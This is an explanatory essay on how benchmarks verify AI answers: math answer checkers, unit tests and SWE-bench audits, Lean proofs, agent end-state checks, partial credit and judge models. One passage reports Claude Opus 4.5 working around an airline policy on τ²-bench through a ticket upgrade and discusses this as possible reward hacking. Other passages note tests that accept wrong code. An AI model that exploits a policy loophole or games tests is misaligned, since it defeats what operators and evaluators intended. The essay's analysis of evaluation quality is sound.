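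Recall can be far lower on problems with complicated answers. *StudyBench* (2026) tested rules on 6,720 responses to parts of olympiad-style problems. The rules accepted 739, and a judge model then accepted 1,753 of the rest, including rearranged equations and different names for units or constants. If the judge's verdicts were correct, the rules had a recall of about 30%. The model under test would have scored 11% with the rules alone and 37% with the judge's help. StudyBench assumed that the judge would have accepted everything the rules accepted, so its figures can't show whether the rules accepted any wrong answers.

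### Rewrites of the same answer

Testing a verifier on real responses requires someone to label the responses. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction differently. Any verifier that rejects such a rewrite has made an error, and no person or judge model has to confirm it. Xin also looked for false acceptances by making small changes that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

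Xin's September 2026 audit altered 4,990 answers using 43 kinds of change and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifier configurations. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Because 2,000 of the answers were synthetic, Xin also reported separate results for the answers from existing datasets.

| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites on which it returned a verdict | Rewrites accepted, existing datasets only |
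|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 87.8% |
| String, then numeric, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 100% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | 100% | 57.5% |

Xin's results don't show that the string normaliser is the best of the four configurations, because Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. The normaliser's 95.2% excludes unreduced fractions such as 2/4 and rewrites of sets, all of which it rejected. The percentages also depend on the mix of rewrites. Changes to spaces and punctuation made up about half of those counted for the LaTeX configuration.

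The lowest figure also comes from an unusual configuration, which could extract only plain expressions even though many of Xin's answers were in LaTeX. Hugging Face recommends extracting both LaTeX and plain expressions from model responses unless the evaluator controls the format.

The most useful finding is that spaces and punctuation caused most of the false rejections, 93.0% in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain-expression configuration. Both configurations accepted the LaTeX code for one half but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. Fixing such an error takes much less work than adding new algebra to a program. Math-Verify's documentation lists stray dots and spaces among the faults the library repairs, but an evaluator should test this on a few known answers before relying on it.

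The configuration with three stages of comparison accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict, but it gave no verdict on the other 12.7%, usually because it couldn't parse the expression. If an evaluator counts a missing verdict as a wrong answer, these failures become false rejections.

Evaluators rarely report such details, although the two Math-Verify configurations gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. The verdict can also depend on which other software is installed. A component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, checks algebraic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise only compares strings. Xin recommends that evaluators report the verifier, its version and its settings with the score.

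Xin's percentages don't show how many points a real model would lose, because models don't produce all these rewrites equally often. A model that never ends its answer with a full stop wouldn't be affected by the most common error.

### Better rules and their effect on scores

Defenders of rules can reply that most of these errors come from bad rules, and that evaluators should write better ones. Hugging Face did this for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when all 3,751 submitted models were marked again with the new rules on 1,324 hard mathematics problems, they gained 61 correct answers on average, or 4.66 percentage points.

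The old verifier failed at every stage. It missed answers in a LaTeX box, couldn't read matrices or intervals, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Hugging Face developed Math-Verify, so it has an interest in showing that the tool works, and a higher score doesn't prove that the grading is better. However, Huang and colleagues' precision figures suggest that few of the newly accepted answers were wrong.

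The gains were uneven. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores because they usually put the final answer in a box. Qwen models more than doubled theirs. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially. The errors depended on how each developer's models formatted their answers, so they distorted comparisons between systems, which Quasar's researchers had hoped would stay valid despite a verifier's errors.

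Numeric tolerance can matter as much as extraction. Anthropic fixed a CORE-Bench rule that had rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would have accepted 96.12 without a judge model. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after the repairs, but it is unknown how much of the rise came from this fix, because Anthropic also corrected other faults and changed the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools.

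But the same tolerance also causes false acceptances. Xin's three-stage configuration allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Overall, it accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers on which it returned a verdict, while the other three configurations accepted none.

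A relative tolerance suits measurements but not counts, since a count of 10,000 is either right or wrong. The author therefore has to choose a tolerance for each item, or at least for each type of answer. The Hugging Face user hjkim00 posted a copy of grading code that uses the same 0.01% tolerance. According to a comment in the code, the tolerance significantly affects results on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers.

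### Stricter answer formats

Defenders of rules also reply that the prompt can restrict the form of the response. If the prompt asks for an angle in radians, 45° is no longer a correct response, and the verifier needs no rule for degrees. Albert writes that clever design is often enough to make grading automatic. His example asks how many legs an animal has and tells the model to return only an integer, so that exact match can check the answer. Turning the question into multiple choice is a common version of this approach.

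Models can now follow such formats very reliably. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, all 792 responses in the main experiment had the required format, and the verifier could read 789 of the answers. Even if all three unreadable answers were correct, marking them wrong would have lowered measured accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Compliance was much worse on the old Open LLM Leaderboard. Its verifier required every answer to appear in the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The prompt included five worked examples that ended this way, but many models solved the problem and ended with a different sentence, so the score partly measured whether a model copied the closing phrase. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a leaderboard user, SandInTheDunes, noticed a large gap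 in mathematics scores between the basic version of a Qwen model and the version trained to follow instructions. The leaderboard's staff replied that the instruction-trained models weren't following the format of the examples.

A strict format can also change how well a model answers, even if the model follows it perfectly. Albert's code cuts each response off after five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is enough to give the number of legs, but not to work through a problem. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* compared responses with and without a draft before the final answer. In 198 pairs, 118 answers were correct with a draft (60%) and 92 without one (46%). An evaluator who allows only the final answer therefore measures both what the model knows and how well it can answer without written working.

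The format may also give away part of the answer. "List all solutions as a set" suggests that there are several, and "Give the answer as a multiple of π" excludes most numbers. Such instructions help the model as well as the verifier. Showing the model a list of options helped even more in the same experiment. It got 118 of 198 answers right with options and 67 without.

A reasonable compromise is to allow the model to write working of any length and ask for the answer alone on the last line. The verifier then has to extract that line, which can also go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. Some evaluators now use a cascade of rules and a judge model, as in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026).

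## The case for running the answer and inspecting the result

The rules in the previous section compare a model's answer with what the question's author wrote. Some answers allow a more direct test. An evaluator can run a computer program, look in a database for the reservation an agent claims to have made, or have software check every step of a formal proof. Proponents of such verifiers argue that what an answer does is better evidence than how it is worded, and that a single test can accept every solution that works, including ones the test's author never imagined.

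The advantage is clearest for code, because a function that sorts a list can be written correctly in countless ways, and two correct versions may have hardly a line in common. A string comparison with a reference program would reject nearly all of them. Liu, Xia and colleagues point out in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) that measures of shared wording are unreliable for programs for this reason. A test that runs the function on [3, 1, 2] and checks that it returns [1, 2, 3] accepts every correct version. In the set notation used earlier, the test checks whether a response belongs to A_Q without comparing it with a particular member.

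### Unit tests and SWE-bench's rule

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tests from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. Each item starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that a developer has already resolved with a pull request (a proposed code change).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that come with each item. One set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, so it detects damage to functions that already worked. The model receives the issue and the code but not the tests, and its change counts as correct only if every test in both sets passes.

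Each set of tests can catch failures that the other misses. A model that changes nothing passes all the tests for existing functions but fails the ones for the issue. A model that fixes the reported bug by deleting much of the program might pass the tests for the issue but fail the ones for existing functions.

An evaluator can also combine unit tests with other checks. Anthropic describes a task in which an agent must fix a login page that accepts an empty password. Unit tests verify that the page rejects empty and missing passwords, a separate check looks for the blocked attempt in the security log, and standard tools scan the code for errors.

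### Wrong code that passes

Unit tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. HumanEval, an older set of 164 short Python problems, had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. One problem asks for the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that doesn't keep its members in order. The elements happened to come out sorted for the lists in the original tests, so the wrong function passed.

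Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such errors. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and proposes difficult inputs. EvalPlus then alters these inputs many times, for example by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. It discards any input that breaks the problem's assumptions, such as a negative number where the problem needs a positive one, because two correct programs may handle that input differently. It runs the reference solution and the model's code on the remaining inputs and compares the results.

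EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem to 764.1, about 80 times the original number. Across 26 models, the largest drop in measured pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts counted. Two openly available models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beat ChatGPT on the enlarged set but not on the original tests. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. More tests can't fix those errors, because EvalPlus treats the reference solution's output as correct.

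Weak tests inflate scores more when a model gets several attempts. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but the tests accept 5% of its wrong attempts. If the attempts are independent, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues cut the enlarged set to an average of 16.1 tests per problem and found it similarly effective. One way they chose tests was mutation testing, in which a program plants a single bug in the reference solution, such as "<" in place of "≤", and records which tests catch it. An evaluator can use the same method to check whether a set of tests rejects wrong code.

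### Correct code that fails

Tests can also require something that isn't in the prompt. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such problems from SWE-bench by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. This produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

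OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. In the detailed results, this group is slightly broader and includes problems with serious faults in the tests, the description or both.

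In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced one way of writing the solution. For example, a problem from the pylint project requires a program to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is not named in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. In a problem from the sympy project, the prompt describes one issue, but the tests check all three that the developer's original change fixed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

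The 59.4% figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 found difficult. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those problems accept some solutions, but they may reject other correct ones or accept wrong ones.

Overly strict tests also favour a model that was trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that worked only from the issue would probably have failed.

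OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It had a commercial reason to drop the old one, because Anthropic's models had held the top score on it for most of its history. But OpenAI published the examples above in enough detail for others to check them.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported similar faults in the replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

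The best score on the public tasks had by then reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were not known to be broken, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these passes may be false acceptances. According to the engineers, tests that check too little were the most common fault, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, though the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Other passes may be correct solutions that happened to match an overly strict test.

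OpenAI attributes the problem to how the tests were written. Developers write tests in a pull request to confirm one specific change, rather than to recognise every other solution, and they can rely on the surrounding discussion to fill in the details. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### Code that passes but that maintainers reject

Even sound tests check only what the code does, while a project's maintainers also have to read and extend it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects, which account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models. They decided whether they would merge each change or ask for more work, without being told whether a person or a model had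 written it.

Maintainers disagree with one another, and a strict reviewer would make any model look bad. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the automated score was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

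Only some of the rejections expose errors in the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench was not designed to measure. They rejected others because the change did not resolve the issue or broke other code, so the tests had falsely accepted those changes.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed since. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

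METR also looked for false rejections. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Chance may explain part of the difference, because with 27 issues the 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%. The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject some correct solution, even if a given model's solution was wrong. METR counted issues for which a maintainer would merge a rejected change, and maintainers turn down plenty of code that works.

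### Proofs checked in Lean

A mathematical proof covers every input, not just the few that a unit test tries. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. The item's author writes a statement in Lean, the model supplies a proof, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel accepts any valid proof, whatever approach it takes, so nobody has to read the proofs to grade them.

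Checking a proof in Lean gives more certainty than any set of tests, but only about the statement as written in Lean. A person, or often a language model, has to translate the original problem from ordinary mathematical prose, and the kernel has no access to that prose. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof establishes a different statement from the one intended.

Subtraction can easily make a Lean statement mean something its author didn't intend. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If an author declares a and b as natural numbers and states that a − b + b = a, the statement is false, because 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3, and no model can prove it. The same declaration can also make a problem too easy. "a − b is never negative" is false for integers in general but trivially true for Lean's natural numbers.

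In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They wrote programs to search for common mistakes, such as a subtraction that might stop at zero or a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. The programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 published versions of the benchmarks, which had about 10,000 statements in all. For 398 of these warnings, the computer could also prove a fault, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false.

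These counts aren't error rates, because many of the versions are copies of one another, so the same fault can appear several times, and a warning may concern a harmless line. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398. The programs found 199 axioms there, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a model could cite.

Finding other faults takes a reader who understands the mathematics. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version leaves out the second part. Problem 124, from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had a similar fault. Its Lean statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

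Ammanamanchi and colleagues then measured the effect on scores. They corrected 20 statements with proven faults by hand. Two models had solved none of the original versions, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores instead. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, pass rates fell when the researchers switched to a human-repaired version. When a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, their effects on its score partly cancel out.

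Language models can help find bad translations. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for an AI audit that compares each Lean statement with the published paper. The instructions suggest testing special cases, which takes little effort and can expose a definition that behaves oddly at zero. But models raise many false alarms, so an expert still has to read whatever they flag. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

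The evaluator must also make sure that the kernel checks the proof. A bug in older versions of Lean let some unfinished proofs appear successful, including at least three that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed as solutions.

### The end state an agent leaves

When an agent's task ends with a changed file or database, as with the flight booking mentioned earlier, the verifier checks the file or database instead of the agent's closing message. According to Anthropic, WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, checks online orders in the shop's stored data because a confirmation page might appear even if no order was placed.

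OSWorld extends the method to a whole desktop computer. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a saved copy of a virtual machine and a script. The saved copy gives every agent the same open applications and files at the start. When the agent finishes, the script inspects the machine and returns a score. Depending on the task, it may read files, application settings, database contents or the properties of buttons and menus.

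Checking only for the requested change can miss unintended ones. An agent might book the right flight but cancel another by mistake, and a search for the new reservation would still succeed. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, guards against this by comparing the whole final database with the expected one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) states that the two must be identical and that the agent's replies must contain all the information the task calls for. A string search checks the replies, so this part of τ-bench has the weaknesses of exact matching. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, runs separate tests for the requested result and for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

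Requiring an identical database assumes that each task has one correct end state and that the task's author worked it out correctly. Princeton University's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or description. The companion page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that the expected end state in some tasks broke the airline's own policy, for example by including a forbidden cancellation. An agent that followed the policy would fail these tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports in *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* that it has since corrected many tasks, partly with fixes from Amazon and Anthropic.

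Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often benchmarks wrongly record a failure. They took 150 attempts recorded as failures in five benchmarks, with screenshots of every step. Two language models reviewed all of them, and two groups of people then reviewed 104, including every case on which the models had disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected it, and in the other 7 the task was broken.

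| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct results rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena's result supports the case for end-state checks, because its verifier reads specific records and fields in a business database. But 24 failures is a small sample. If 10% of the verifier's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would still have an 8% chance of containing no errors. OSWorld also inspects the end state and did worse, mostly because its scripts did not recognise alternative solutions. One of its tasks asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

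AssistantBench compares a written answer with a reference answer. Five of its tasks broke because they relied on the live web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that had stopped working. Dong and colleagues reviewed only attempts scored as failures, so their figures can't show how often these benchmarks accept an attempt that went wrong.

### A better solution marked as a failure

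Claude Opus 4.5 was given a harder case on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to change flights. The airline's policy forbids changes to such tickets, so the expected outcome was a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead proposed upgrading the ticket to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed for any customer, and then changing the flights, which it allowed for tickets in higher cabins. The customer would pay more but get the flights he wanted.

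The benchmark marked this solution as a failure. Anthropic calls it insightful and legitimate, and it left the customer better off than a refusal would have. But Anthropic also concedes that in other settings, clever ways around an intended limit could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in a way its author didn't intend.

Whether the verdict was wrong depends on what the airline meant by its policy. If it only wanted to stop changes at the basic economy price, the model did the job well and the verdict was a false rejection. If it wanted to stop these customers from changing flights at all, the model had found a loophole and deserved to fail. Anthropic's system card, a technical document it published with the model, is consistent with the second reading. In a passage that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic reports that the behaviour stopped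 when the policy stated explicitly that it was meant to prevent any path to a change. Inspecting the database could not have settled the question, because the prompt was ambiguous.

### Full completion or partial credit

When a task has many parts, the evaluator also has to decide how to score an unfinished attempt. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 long computer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent filing an expense claim has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and react to a new message that arrives while it is working. Under the original OSWorld's pass-or-fail rule, an agent that missed only the last check would score zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

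OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into an average of about 27 checkpoints and compares the end state with all of them. The agent may reach the checkpoints in any order. Programs do most of the checking, while judge models decide 11.53% of the total score, on matters such as whether an email suits its context.

*RSIAgent* (2026) gives formulas for the two ways of reporting the result. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then:

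Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

For three tasks with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the partial score is 80 and the binary score is 33. The gap tends to widen as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of 27 independent, equally weighted checkpoints, its expected partial score is 95, but it completes only 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, of the tasks. In practice, the gap is smaller because one early mistake can make an agent fail several checkpoints.

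Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original experiments, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% on the same runs. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for two other models. One completed 18.5% of the tasks and had a partial score of 48.4%, and the other completed 21.2% and had a partial score of 53.3%.

A reader who doesn't know which rule a score follows can therefore badly misjudge how two models compare. Suppose one announcement gives 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 by the binary rule, and another gives 72.6% for a different model with partial credit. The second model appears to be 52 points ahead, but Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54.8% with partial credit, so the lead on that scale is 17.8 points. A reader also can't tell from either announcement how many tasks the second model finished. The set of tasks can differ too. *RSIAgent* used only the 82 tasks that run offline,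 so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on all 108.

The binary rule is closer to what a user needs from an unsupervised agent, because an expense claim with the wrong amount is of little use even if every other field is right. But it magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If each checkpoint wrongly rejects a correct result 0.5% of the time, and these errors are independent, about 13% of perfect attempts at a task with 27 checkpoints will fail. Partial credit would lower the score of those attempts only slightly, and it also distinguishes between models that rarely complete a task.

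With partial credit, an agent can earn points for work that doesn't serve the request. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the verifier checks only the places along the way, a driving route through the same places also gets credit. The researchers searched for such loopholes by hand, by running tests that coding agents wrote, and by reading strong models' attempts. They also looked for correct results that scored too low. Where they couldn't make the verifier flexible enough, they tightened the instruction or removed the task.

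## The case for a judge model that compares with a reference answer

Many answers can't be checked by running a program or inspecting a database. A one-sentence explanation of why bacteria lack a nucleus, for example, can be worded correctly in too many ways for an exact match. Evaluators have often turned such questions into multiple choice. In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues argued that this was no longer necessary. They proposed showing the model only the question, letting it answer in its own words, and having a second model decide whether the response matches a reference answer.

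The method is older than their paper, and they claim only that it has recently become good enough. Llama 2 7B Chat, from July 2023, was poor at matching answers. By 2025, small models that anyone could download did this almost as well as human graders.

### Multiple choice without the question

To show what is wrong with multiple choice, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest.

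| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2, questions about common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |

The options contain clues to the correct answer. In a biology question from MMLU-Pro, the correct option lists six parts of a cell, while every other option lists three items. In a chemistry question, the correct option is "0", while all the others end in "J/K", a unit of entropy.

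Adding more wrong options can make the correct one easier to recognise. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra options that took MMLU-Pro from four per question to ten. If the trained model recognised some correct options and guessed at random on the remaining questions, it recognised about 19% of the correct options on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. Removing the clues is also hard. GoldenSwag is a cleaned version of the everyday reasoning test HellaSwag, intended to reduce such shortcuts, but the trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

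These results show how many points a model can get from the options alone, but not how many points an ordinary model gets this way when it also sees the question. Qwen3-4B was specially trained to find the clues, and without that training it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might ignore the clues when it can see the question.

### Why matching is usually easier than judging

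Experiments support the earlier point that judging a response without a reference can be nearly as hard as answering the question. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen models were about as accurate at answering questions from MMLU-Pro and MATH (a set of competition problems) as at checking each option separately. Choosing among all the options was much easier for the models.

A judge with a reference answer may not need to solve the problem. In tests by Huang and colleagues, rules rejected the answer 45° because the reference was π/4. A small DeepSeek model converted degrees to radians and accepted the answer, without using the trigonometry that the question required.

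Checking a response directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference answer, as with the graph that must contain a cycle. A judge that compares a response with a reference graph has to decide whether the two have the same structure, which is the graph isomorphism problem. Chandak and colleagues describe this problem as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of difficult problems. Nobody has proved that it is NP-hard, although no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

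It can also be very hard to tell whether two mathematical proofs make the same argument. If a proof is written in Lean, Lean's kernel can check it without a reference proof.

### What the judge is told

Chandak and colleagues prompt their judge with the question, the reference answer and the response. They instruct it to decide only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct. The response must contain at least as much information as the reference but may be more specific, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". Numbers match if they differ by less than 1% of their average. The judge reasons step by step and ends with a 1 or a 0 between two tags, where a program can find it.

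The reference answer to the question about the shop's orders is "12.5%". If the response is "one in eight", the judge has to convert the fraction to a percentage and should output 1. If the response is "about 12%", the numbers differ by 0.5, or 4.1% of their average, and the judge should output 0.

A judge that follows this prompt can still accept wrong answers. Suppose the question is what kind of animal appears in a story, the animal is a poodle and the reference is "dog". The judge would accept "Labrador", which is wrong. The 1% tolerance also causes errors with dates. If the reference is 1969, a judge that follows the instruction literally will accept 1985, because it is within 1%. An evaluator can avoid both errors by using a more specific reference and a separate rule for dates.

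The prompt also allows a response to include additional correct answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the response lists Paris and Lyon, the judge has to decide whether Lyon is correct too, even though the prompt tells it not to assess correctness. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague or multiple answers.

*StudyBench*, the physics benchmark, has a longer prompt with separate instructions for different types of answer. The judge may allow an error of about 2% when a problem asks for an estimate. If the reference is "tidal forces", the judge should accept "differential gravitational pull from the companion" but reject "radiation pressure", which is a different mechanism. It should also ignore mistakes in the working if the final answer matches.

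Both prompts require a yes-or-no verdict. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, has a third verdict for responses that don't attempt an answer. This lets an evaluator distinguish unanswered questions from wrong answers.

### Agreement on mathematics

Chandak and colleagues first tested answer matching on the hardest problems in MATH. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems and treated the verdicts of Math-Verify, a rule-based verifier, as correct. They then used Scott's pi to measure how well other grading methods agreed with Math-Verify. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

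| Way of grading | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters), with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice by likelihood | 0.07 |

With the reference answer, a model with about 1/400 as many parameters as DeepSeek V3 was a much better grader than DeepSeek V3 was without it. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of grading errors were false acceptances, where the tested model picked the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it had no options.

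The last method in the table shows the model only the question, measures how likely the model is to produce each option, and takes the most likely option as its answer. The model can't write out its working, which may be why the method's verdicts were almost unrelated to the true ones.

When the model judged one option at a time, it had to accept the correct option and reject all the others. It scored about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a pi of 0.43 with scores near 50% means the method disagreed with Math-Verify on more than a quarter of the problems. The errors offset each other, so an evaluator who compared only the scores would have thought the methods equivalent.

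The experiment is limited because it treats Math-Verify's verdicts as the truth, and Math-Verify rejects some correct answers. It shows that a small judge can reproduce the verdicts of good rules, which is weak evidence for using a judge where rules already work. Answers in ordinary language are a stronger test.

### Agreement with human graders

Chandak and colleagues ran that test on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They removed the multiple-choice options and kept the correct one as the reference answer.

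Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", make no sense without their options. The researchers used DeepSeek V3 to screen about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions for this problem, and about 5,500 passed. They chose 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 to each of four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. All four models also answered every GPQA-Diamond question, producing 792 responses.

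Two of the paper's authors independently compared the responses with the references. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both considered suitable.

On these questions, recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Small Qwen3 models did almost as well. Judges without a reference did much worse, and more than 80% of the strongest one's errors came from accepting wrong answers. Multiple-choice results agreed with the human graders even less.

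This is good evidence that current models can recognise a paraphrase. It is weaker evidence that the accepted answers were true, because the human graders used the same reference answers as the judges. The graders had web search and calculators, but Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some questions require subject expertise and that individual marks may be noisy.

The filtering also removed the questions on which answer matching is most likely to fail. A question with several correct answers needs several references, or a judge will reject some correct responses. Law, psychology and history lost a large share of their questions, while subjects with numeric answers lost fewer. The results therefore support answer matching for questions with one clear answer, and Chandak and colleagues limit their claim to such questions.

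### Scores, rankings and cost

Scores on the suitable GPQA-Diamond questions dropped by more than 20% when models had to answer without options, and the best models that Chandak and colleagues tested scored about 60%. A benchmark that looks nearly solved as multiple choice can therefore still separate strong models when its questions are free-form.

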